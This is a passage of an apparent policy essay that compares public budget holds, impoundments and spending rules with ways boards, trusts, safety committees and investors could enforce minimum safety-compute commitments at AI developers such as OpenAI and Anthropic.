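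The study relies on rough measures. A fall in the price of a country's main export can damage its public finances even if the government has carried out every reform, so macroeconomic figures will sometimes indicate a breach where there was none. Such errors alone would not make the Bank appear softer on governments that voted with the United States, but those governments may have differed from others in ways that also affected the payments they received.

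Some newer work gives powerful members a smaller role. Winter et al. (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, note that prominent earlier studies judged how demanding a loan was by counting its conditions. They find that powerful members do not determine other important aspects of the conditions. Their finding concerns how the Bank writes its terms, so enforcement could still be uneven. Staff could draft the same demanding reforms for two governments and then stop payment to only one.

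Most development banks have since moved to prior actions, which are reforms that a government must complete before the bank approves the loan, according to the Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of the banks' evaluation offices. This spares the lender the hardest decision, whether to stop paying halfway through. The network reports that policy-based lending is associated with good outcomes and that results at the Asian Development Bank improved sharply. But it cautions that attributing a country's progress to the loan is not easy. Prior actions make attribution harder, because a bank can treat a loan as successful once it approves a release, and by then the borrower has already met the conditions. The loan would therefore count as a success even if the government had already decided to make the reforms without it.

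### A quarter of a travel budget

In late 2025, members of Congress wanted the full video of an attack on an alleged drug-smuggling boat, in which US forces killed two survivors of an earlier strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to release it publicly. Congress responded in the annual defence policy act, which the president signed on 18 December (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025).

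Under the act, Hegseth's office could spend only 75 per cent of its travel money until he gave the two armed services committees "unedited video of strikes" (bill text quoted in The Independent). He also had to hand over the orders for the strikes (Stars and Stripes, 2025) and a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine (Washington Examiner, *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit 'unedited video' of boat strikes*).

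These conditions are about as easy to check as conditions can be, but their wording still left some room for dispute. Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reports that Hegseth showed the footage of the September attack to members of the two committees, and someone might argue that this counted as providing it. Lawmakers evidently disagreed. Six months after the act became law, they were still asking for the complete video, and the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking for a Ukraine report that Congress had required.

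The committee responded with a draft of the next year's act that would withhold more of the travel money, 75 per cent. It again demanded footage of the boat strikes, and also demanded the findings of investigations into several other operations, including the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A Senate staffer told Copp and Robertson that the committee was trying "to use all the tools for more enforcement" (*Senate targets Hegseth's travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack*). Politico took the larger hold as a sign that lawmakers "still haven't gotten the information they want", according to Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth's Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents*. The final bill was still under negotiation after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

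The original hold may not have prevented any of Hegseth's trips before the committee approved its new draft in mid-June. If his office spent evenly through the year, it would not have reached the 75 per cent limit until the end of June. Copp and Robertson report that it was unclear how close he was to the limit. A hold on 75 per cent of the funds would start to restrict an office that spends evenly at the end of December, only days after the date the previous act became law.

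The hold was also legally weak. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) notes that the defence policy act does not itself provide funding, so the condition was in a different statute from the one that granted the travel money. The Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, does not consider breaching such a condition a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

### Large sums and small ones

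The table sets out what each case reveals about refusal after a breach.

| Case | Easiest condition to check | Known breach | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS modernization | Submission of a reviewed plan | An interim plan in 2000 met only some conditions | Later plans passed, and the IRS received nearly all the money voted before 2004 |
| EU recovery fund | Numerical targets, such as buildings renovated | Projects ran late | Payments ran late too, but the number finally refused is unclear |
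| Frontex reserve | Hiring 20 monitors | Unclear | Unclear |
| World Bank adjustment loans | Some economic figures | Repeated in some countries | The Bank often kept paying, especially governments close to the United States |
| Defence travel budget | Delivery of a video and reports | Lawmakers were still waiting after six months | A quarter remained on hold by law, perhaps without stopping any travel |

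The last two cases offer the clearest contrast because both threats were weak under the compliance condition, but for different reasons. Adjustment loans gave governments a great deal to lose, but the Bank had to decide to stop each payment, and it often chose to pay. Congress's hold on the travel money continued without anyone having to decide, so refusal was close to certain, but the office had very little to lose.

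This may be more than a coincidence. A legislature can easily let an official's travel money expire because the public loses little. Withholding a quarter of the money for ships or soldiers' pay would have hurt the legislature too, so Hegseth could reasonably have expected it to give in. The five cases are too few to establish a rule and were not chosen at random, but they suggest that funders find it easiest to hold firm when the sum is too small to change anyone's mind.

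A hold can also have some influence without a final refusal. The IRS eventually received almost all of its money, but it made more documented changes than any other recipient here. GAO reviewed it year after year and gave it specific tasks that the next review could check. Hegseth's office faced one deadline with no review, and Frontex faced several demands that depended on somebody's judgement. Repeated reviews may therefore account for much of the influence that people attribute to the threat of refusal, although a recipient can easily mark a task as complete before finishing it, as the IRS did.

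All this checking delays spending, and public auditors rarely calculate by how long. The IRS approved its plan for 2004 on 24 October 2003, and GAO briefed the appropriations subcommittees on it on 8 March, 136 days later. Money can sit in a Treasury account that long without losing much value, but a company that rents chips loses the value of any time they sit idle. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. If a budget holder had withheld a quarter of that capacity for 136 days, Anthropic would have paid about $1.1 billion for idle chips, unless it could have used them to serve customers in the meantime.

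## Why withholding safety money does not make a company spend it

A freeze hurts recipients only if they wanted the money. The IRS wanted new computers and Hegseth's office wanted to travel, so a hold on their budgets could hurt them at least a little. A developer that gives its safety team less than it promised would apparently rather use the chips for something else, so freezing the team's share doesn't hurt the developer's managers.

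Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of R&D compute and promises 200 of them to safety. It uses only 60 for safety and the other 940 for capability work. Whoever controls the budget then freezes the missing 140 units of safety compute until the developer explains the shortfall, much as Congress withholds money from an agency that misses a deadline.

| | Safety compute | Capability compute |
|---|---|---|
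| What the developer promised | 200 | 800 |
| What it delivered | 60 | 940 |
| After a freeze on the missing 140 | 60 | 940 |
| After a freeze on all safety compute | 0 | 1,000 |

The first freeze changes nothing, because it only forbids the developer to use the 140 units for safety, and those units are already running capability jobs. If the purse-holder freezes all the safety compute, the safety team loses its last 60 units and the managers gain them. In the compliance condition, the managers' *V* is zero under the first freeze and negative under the second. Either freeze also lets the managers blame the purse-holder for the shortfall.

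A freeze might work on leaders who value safety research but have neglected it, though a reminder would probably work on them too. Some developers might fall short because they cannot find enough researchers to use 200 units, and a freeze would not help them recruit. The purse-holder would have to withhold capability compute instead to hurt a developer that prefers capability work.

### Ceilings and minimums

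A ceiling is much easier to enforce than a minimum spending requirement. An agency exceeds a ceiling when an official signs a contract, so a colleague can refuse to approve the contract and an auditor can later name whoever signed it. An underspend has no such signature because it results from a year of small decisions, each of which may have looked reasonable at the time.

It can also take most of the year to establish that a developer has broken an annual minimum. Suppose the developer promised an average of 200 units over twelve months, or 2,400 unit-months, and is delivering 60 a month. After *t* months it still has to deliver 2,400 − 60*t*. If it gave safety all 1,000 of its units, it could deliver at most 1,000 × (12 − *t*) in the time left. The amount remaining exceeds that maximum only after about 10.2 months, so until then a manager can insist that the developer will catch up. With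 a quarterly minimum of 600 unit-months, the purse-holder would know after about two and a half months.

Under the US Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly overspends can go to prison, but the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which covers underspending, has no penalty for individual officials.

### When a president will not spend

Since at least Thomas Jefferson's time, presidents have withheld money that Congress appropriated, as Roy Ash, President Nixon's budget director, told senators in 1973. Nixon did so on a far larger scale. According to GAO's *B-135564* (1973), OMB reported $8.7 billion of impoundments in February 1973, about 3.5 per cent of the year's federal spending. That figure excluded $6 billion for waste treatment plants, and a Library of Congress study put the total at about $18 billion.

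Ash argued that somebody had to choose what to cut. Without cuts, spending would reach $261 billion, $11 billion more than taxes and permitted borrowing would supply. Congress had voted on each programme without first settling the total. Senator Sam Ervin replied that President Nixon could have asked Congress for power to cut every programme in equal proportion, and was instead replacing Congress's priorities with his own. A developer with too few chips could defend a cut to its safety team much as Ash did, and Ervin's reply would apply there too.

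The dispute over waste treatment reached the Supreme Court in *Train v. City of New York* (1975). Congress had authorised up to $5 billion for 1973 and $6 billion for 1974 to help cities build sewage works, and had written that the sums "shall be allotted" among the states. The administration allotted only $2 billion and $3 billion, pointing out that Congress had put "not to exceed" before the totals and had deleted "all" from the phrase "all sums". The Court held that these changes did not allow the administration to allot less than the full amounts. It ruled only on what this statute required and left open whether presidents have any constitutional power to withhold money.

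By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act, which lets the president withhold money in two ways. A deferral postpones spending, but only for limited reasons and not past the end of the fiscal year. A proposed rescission asks Congress to cancel the money for good. In both cases, the president must first send Congress a special message that identifies the money and explains the decision. If he proposes a rescission, he may then hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling the money in that time, he must release it.

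When the executive withholds money without sending Congress a message, GAO must report the withholding to Congress. GAO can also sue for the money's release, but it must first notify Congress and then wait for 25 days of congressional session. It sued in 1975 over housing subsidies, and the case ended when the administration released the funds. GAO's findings do not bind an agency without a court order, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *NIH Committed Unlawful Impoundment* (2025).

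### Waiting for the money to expire

Most annual appropriations lapse on 30 September, so a president who proposes a rescission a few days earlier can use the 45-day period to withhold the money until it expires. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission. In 2025, President Trump used one to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

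He did it again on 25 September 2026, with $810 million from 11 accounts. About $567 million came from programmes for refugees and other non-citizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). Forty-five days would have run to 9 November, but the money was due to expire in five days, and the House was in recess until after the elections.

The White House cited "long-neglected Presidential authorities" in the Impoundment Control Act, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*. It interprets the Act as letting the president hold money for 45 days even if the money expires first. It also argues that some of the refugee money is no longer needed because fewer people are crossing the border illegally. Four days after the proposal, GAO replied in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter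 to congressional leaders, that the Act requires the money to be available unless Congress cancels it. Russell Vought, the OMB director, called GAO "hyper partisan" and accused it of changing its position depending on which party holds the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

GAO's reading seems stronger. If a late message were enough to cancel an appropriation, a president could cancel any annual appropriation by waiting until September, and the requirement that Congress pass a bill would have little effect.

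The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are lawful. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, reports that a lower court in the 2025 case found "no support in the text of the ICA" for the administration's position. The administration told the Supreme Court that the Act sets up a dialogue between Congress and the president, which private groups may not interrupt with lawsuits. The Court let the withholding continue during the case, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs and seeming open to the argument about private lawsuits. The Center argues that a president who sends his proposal after the House has left can hardly claim to be holding a dialogue with Congress.

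The 2026 proposal covered domestic programmes, so the foreign affairs argument does not apply. Ten non-profit groups sued over the president's plan to cancel $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had voted for housing counselling (National Urban League, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Late on 30 September, Judge Jia Cobb suspended that night's deadline so that the money would not lapse before she had heard both sides (Hood-Nuño, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*, 2026). The government objected that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). Cobb heard arguments in late November and had not given a final ruling by the end of the month (Public Radio East, *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute*,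 2026). Some counselling agencies had already cut staff and opening hours because of the delay.

Her order protects about 7 per cent of the $810 million. Some researchers have won back grants on other grounds. On 16 November, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that requires two federal agencies to keep paying $59 million in grants to University of California researchers, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*. An appeals court had found that the administration probably violated the researchers' free speech by cancelling grants because of their views. The administration argued that a government may choose which views it pays to promote. The ruling does little for a programme that officials simply do not want to fund. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that, under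 the same appeals court's decision, grantees without a free-speech claim must go to a separate court for contract disputes.

Some members of Congress want to close the gap. One House bill would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires. Two senators tried to pass a bill that would ban rescission proposals within 90 days of expiry and nullify the latest proposal, but another senator blocked it.

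A safety team is in a worse position than the housing groups, because a judge can suspend an appropriation's expiration date but cannot restore lost chip time.

### The agency for patient safety

Officials can also leave money unspent without proposing a rescission. In June 2026, Vought told a House subcommittee that there was "no concerted effort" to hold money back. He said OMB was slow to release it partly because "we're trying to assess what it's being spent on", according to Talking Points Memo's *Vought Claims OMB Won’t Try to Force Congress to Approve More Rescissions*. He also said he had no plans for a rescission, but the president proposed one less than three months later.

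In 2025, the health department stopped its agencies from publishing notices of the meetings at which experts review grant applications. Without these notices, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could not complete a key step in awarding grants. From February to June it committed about $12.8 billion, 62 per cent of the amount in the same months of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration broke law by halting $8B in NIH funding, GAO finds*. It also cancelled more than 1,800 grants. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) found that withholding the grant money violated the Impoundment Control Act.

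The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a small part of the same department, studies how to make medical care safer. It is the closest public parallel to an AI developer's safety team. For 2025, Congress appropriated lump sums for its research. The department then dismissed the staff who administered grants, and the agency awarded fewer grants. About $78 million went unspent, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*.

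GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, decision B-337872 of 7 October 2026, found that this too was an illegal impoundment. GAO accepted that a lump sum gives an agency wide discretion over which projects to fund, and that instructions in a committee report do not bind it unless the law incorporates them. But an agency that turns down one project must spend the money on another permitted one, and may not keep it because it dislikes all the choices. GAO also found that this was not a programmatic delay, meaning a pause caused by the ordinary work of running a programme.

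The same distinction would work for a developer's promise. Managers could choose between interpretability and tests for deception, but they would have to use the 200 units on one or the other.

GAO published its decision a year and a week after the 2025 fiscal year ended, and by then the pattern had repeated. Congress appropriated $345 million for the agency for 2026, but the agency had spent none of it by April, according to Roll Call's *‘Nobody answers’* (2026). A letter dated 15 July then halted at least 104 grants. When CBS News later published *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency*, the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants, about 4 per cent of its budget.

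The health department gave several reasons. A spokesperson blamed a government shutdown and the late passage of the budget, and said the agency was shifting towards the president's priorities and would award new grants later (Roll Call). Another said the law requires the agency's director to decide whether continuing a grant serves the government's interest (The Spokesman-Review's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies*). The shutdown may explain a slow start to 2026, but not 2025. The new priorities are not a convincing reason either, because journalists examined about 20 of the cancelled grants and found that nearly all overlapped with those priorities (CBS News).

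By July about three-quarters of the agency's staff had left, including all its grant managers. Even if a court restored the money, few people would be left to award it. A developer could likewise meet a compute minimum on paper after its safety researchers had resigned, unless the minimum also covered staff.

### Wording that obliges someone to spend

Four kinds of rule are meant to make a reluctant spender spend. The simplest is mandatory wording, such as "shall" or "not less than". In 2017, Congress provided $95 million that "shall be immediately available and allotted to contract" for parts for a new Coast Guard ship. The Coast Guard could probably have signed the contract by 29 December, but its parent department waited because the House had passed a bill to take the money back. The Coast Guard signed on 29 March 2018. GAO's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2018) found a violation,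 because a bill that only one chamber has passed is not law. By then the money was committed, so GAO took no further action.

That department admitted that the parts themselves were not the reason for the delay. The Veterans Administration had better reasons when it missed legal deadlines for awarding eight contracts in the 1980s. They included staff workload, changes in the projects and unreasonably high bids, and GAO accepted them. Delays of this kind are common in honest programmes, so an official who is reluctant to spend the money can usually find one to use as an excuse. A developer could point to a faulty cluster or an experiment that was not ready.

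Mandatory wording works best when someone outside can sue. In November 2026, Judge Mary McElroy struck down changes to a $4 billion homelessness programme because the housing department had added criteria that let it bypass factors Congress had made mandatory. She gave the department until 31 December to award the money, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Housing Rules Risked Penalising Domestic Abuse Shelters*. The department may appeal. Although the case was about how to divide the money, it shows that a court can set a deadline for spending it. Twenty-two states and several advocacy groups were ready to bring the claim. The patient safety agency's grantees have also sued, and Public Citizen's *Society of General Internal Medicine v. Kennedy* argues in their support that the law requires the agency to run a grant programme. But a duty to run a programme is weaker than a duty to spend a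 stated sum, because officials can run a very small programme.

A developer's safety team, which usually has no enforceable contract, could not ask a judge for its 140 units.

### Maintenance of effort

Maintenance-of-effort rules stop a recipient from using a grant to replace its own spending. For example, a US state that takes a federal special education grant must keep its own special education spending at or above the previous year's level. If it falls short, the federal government cuts a later grant by the amount of the shortfall.

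Suppose a state spends 100 on special education and receives a federal grant of 20. If the state cuts its own spending to 90, and the federal government responds by cutting the grant to 10, the state saves 10 but total spending on the pupils falls from 120 to 100. The rule deters officials who want the grant for those pupils, but officials who care only about their general budget still gain from the cut. The penalty falls on the pupils the rule was meant to protect, much as a freeze on safety compute falls on the safety team.

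States can also reclassify other spending as special education, or ask for a waiver when revenue falls sharply. A state may avoid spending more in one year because that would raise the minimum for the next. For AI developers, growth is a bigger problem, because a developer could triple its R&D compute, keep safety at 60 units and still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the minimum would have to be a share of R&D compute.

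### Separate accounts

A legislature can ring-fence money by putting it in a separate account that officials may use for only one purpose. The federal Highway Trust Fund, for example, collects fuel taxes to pay for roads. Ring-fencing stops officials from diverting the money, but it does not make them spend it. Nixon withheld highway money in the early 1970s, one of the impoundments that Ervin asked GAO to examine.

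Ring-fencing could still do more for a safety team than a freeze would. If the developer sets aside 200 units that only the team can use, managers gain nothing by leaving 140 of them idle. Ring-fencing therefore lowers *g*, the gain from diversion in the compliance condition, without a threat to withhold anything. The developer also has some reason to use the idle chips because it is paying for them.

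Managers can get around the arrangement by moving existing safety projects onto the reserved chips. They can also let training jobs borrow idle safety chips. Lending them for one night is sensible, but a safety team may struggle to get them back during a large training run, so the account needs a rule on borrowing.

### Automatic transfer and the year-end rush

A rule can also transfer whatever the spender leaves unspent to someone who will use it. US health insurers, for example, must spend at least 80 per cent of premiums, or 85 per cent for large employers' plans, on medical care and improving its quality. They must refund any shortfall to customers, and no official has to decide to punish them. An equivalent rule for a developer would give the 140 missing units, or their cost, to outside safety researchers. The developer would then give up 200 units whatever it did, so it would save nothing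 by neglecting its own team.

An insurer can meet its minimum by paying more for the same treatment, or by describing office costs as quality improvement. A developer could run safety experiments of little value to stop outsiders from getting its chips, and it would probably do most of this shortly before the deadline.

Public agencies rush to spend money that is about to expire. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of it. This does not prove waste, since a careful agency might keep money for emergencies and then buy things it needs. But the information technology projects they bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings, which is much better evidence of hasty buying.

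A developer that gave safety 60 units a month for ten months would have to provide 900, fifteen times the usual amount, in each of the last two months to reach its annual total. A team used to 60 units would struggle to design enough good experiments in that time. But it could easily repeat old ones at a larger scale, and the logged total would still meet the developer's promise.

Liebman and Mahoney also examined the Justice Department, which may keep unused money for later technology purchases, and found only a small year-end jump in its technology spending. This evidence comes from only one department, but it suggests that letting agencies carry money over reduces the year-end rush. For AI developers, an unlimited carry-over would bring back the problem of back-loading, since managers could keep postponing what they promised. A developer could instead have a quarterly minimum and carry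 up to, say, a tenth of it into the next quarter. That would give the safety team time to prepare a good experiment, and managers would still have to deliver the other nine-tenths on time.

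## Who could withhold money or compute at an AI developer

Someone needs to enforce a minimum for safety compute when managers miss it. In public budgets, the enforcer belongs to a different institution from the spender. At an AI developer, the board of directors, the bodies that appoint the board, investors or governments could fill this role. The enforcer needs the legal power to stop spending, information that does not come only from the managers it is checking, and protection from being removed for refusing to release money or compute.

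### Boards and their committees

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A board can therefore reject a budget, limit the contracts that a chief executive may sign alone, or require approval from a committee of directors for every large training run.

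However, Delaware law does not require a board to decide how managers divide the company's chips. If directors approve only a total, managers can move capacity from safety to training without asking them. The board would have to reserve that decision, for example by resolving that capability work may not take more than 800 of 1,000 units of R&D compute without its consent. A majority of directors could drop that rule at the next meeting, whereas a condition in a US appropriation act lasts until it expires or Congress passes another law.

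Directors have the right to inspect the company's records, but they mostly read what managers prepare for them. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so they have little legal reason to check a safety figure. To find a training run mislabelled as safety research, they would need an auditor who could read the job logs.

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how hard it can be for directors to refuse management and keep their seats. Four directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they lost because the staff could take most of the company's value with them. Withholding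 some chips is a much milder step, so a mass walkout seems less likely. But if the chips were meant for the next big model, employees who own shares would have a similar reason to object.

Boards may soon get better information. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-layer White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

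To control the budget, a board would need an auditor who reports to directors without going through management. But under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's safety controls work, not how much compute its safety researchers receive. A developer could halve its alignment research and still pass if its monitoring worked. The committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but it has no say over the budget under the accord. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient one. As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law.

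Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for months, could see more than a visiting auditor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for external evaluation across the industry, and Altman endorsed the idea, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators even if rivals do not. An embedded evaluator could notice that training jobs keep interrupting the safety team's experiments, which would not show up in a fortnightly compute total. This would help whoever controls the money or compute only if evaluators could see the compute records and report to that person or body directly. Evaluators could not withhold anything themselves, and the company could ask them to leave unless a contract or law prevented it.

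### OpenAI's safety committee and Foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had formal power to delay releases since September 2024, when Altman left the committee, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. A year later, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. In return, OpenAI made commitments about how its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control the new company.

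Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same term.

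Halting a release does not stop the spending, because a developer can keep training an unreleased model and use it for its own research. The approval right might cover more. A decision to start a dangerous training run surely relates to safety in developing models, but this is much less clear for a decision to give the safety team 60 units instead of 200. Kolter might not hear of such a decision, since he sees what directors see, which does not usually include job logs.

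In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Managers made this decision themselves, so no one had to withhold funding. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether the committee could stop a model that managers wanted to release.

The Foundation's main power is over the company's directors, all of whom it appoints and can replace at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The memorandum's list of acts that need this approval does not include the annual budget, a compute contract or a training run. To change how managers divided the chips, the Foundation would have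 to replace directors until the board changed course, unless the safety committee's approval right applied.

Most of those directors would be replacing themselves, because the two boards were identical except for Kolter when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, said that this overlap significantly weakened the power to dismiss (Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

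The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both its own board and the company's. In September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its own board and to the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer at the company. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Removing the company's directors over a budget would require at least four of those nine to vote with Kolter and Christiano.

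Christiano gives the committee expertise that anyone controlling a budget would need to tell alignment research from capability work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee's formal powers will count for little until outsiders can see it use them against managers' wishes.

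A less noticed clause in the California memorandum might do more for safety spending than any power to refuse. The company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to AI models and related tools. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Suppose the Foundation set up its own alignment team and asked for 100 units of compute. The company could object that the clause does not mention compute, or that 100 units is unreasonable, but the board would decide whether the amount was reasonable. Unlike a freeze on the safety budget, this clause lets the Foundation demand resources. It still depends on the Foundation's board, which is made up largely of the company's own directors.

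### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its amended prospectus divides control between two bodies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

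In principle, the Trust could stop a training run without the founders' agreement. It cannot dismiss Amodei or give him orders, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to act through the board. It would first have to persuade its four directors to oppose the run, or replace them. If the other three directors supported Amodei, all four would have to vote together to block the run and, if he went ahead anyway, to dismiss him. The run might finish before these steps were complete.

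The Trust does not manage daily operations (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*), so it probably has to rely on its directors for information about how the company uses its chips, and the directors rely on managers. Mowshowitz concludes that, despite the Trust's four seats out of seven, the founders could overrule it with the support of employees, who hold a special class of share that votes on certain matters. If he is right, a Trust that blocked a training run popular with the staff could lose in much the same way as OpenAI's board did in 2023. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

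Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee as well. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, sits on its nominating committee.

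The founders have the best information and the most secure position. On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, and a chief executive with this much control can keep such a promise more easily than one whom shareholders could remove. But he could also lift his own hold whenever he liked, which the case for copying public budgets rules out.

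Anthropic's listing has also made the financial cost of delay visible in its share price. At the offer price, the founders together own shares worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would still leave them about $30 billion. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, but if they sell because a training run has stopped, everyone in the company can see how far the share price falls. The prospectus warns that decisions made for the mission may reduce the value of the shares, so investors would find it harder to claim later that Anthropic had misled them.

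### Investors who pay in stages

Investors already release money to AI developers in tranches. In April 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from co-investors. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt of data-centre capacity came into use. Amazon's commitment to Anthropic of up to $33 billion includes tranches that depend on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter. Amazon described the milestones in its latest deal, in April 2026, as commercial. That month, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $30 billion of which depends on performance targets.

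None of these conditions concerns safety, and some would work against it. Under Nvidia's plan, OpenAI would have received more money as it ran more computing capacity, so a ceiling on capability compute could have reduced that investment. Commercial milestones have a similar effect, because a developer that needs to raise revenue has good reason to move chips from interpretability research to improving its product.

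An investor could instead hold back, for example, a quarter of each payment until an outside auditor confirmed that the developer had met its safety minimum, and a court could enforce the contract. SoftBank's terms show that investors can attach demanding conditions to large sums. OpenAI had other reasons to restructure, but the $20 billion at stake gave it a strong incentive, and it completed the restructuring in October 2025.

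Competition between investors makes it harder for any one of them to influence a developer by withholding money. Anthropic raised its offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and still sold them at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. A developer in such demand can turn down an investor who asks for safety audits and take the money from someone who doesn't. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a second lender makes refusal more credible because the first cannot finish the project alone. But when dozens of investors want shares, another investor can replace the one who refuses.

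Listing also leaves investors much less money to withhold. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering and raised another $26 billion privately from a group of companies. The total is about $237 billion, before fees and anything it has spent since. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion due on its purchase and lease commitments within 12 months. In effect, the public paid its whole investment in one tranche, since anyone who now buys shares on the exchange pays another shareholder rather than Anthropic.

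The companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They make chips or rent out computing capacity, so a developer that trained less would probably buy less from them or their customers. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If a fight over safety spending lowered the share price by 5 per cent, each would lose more than $5 billion.

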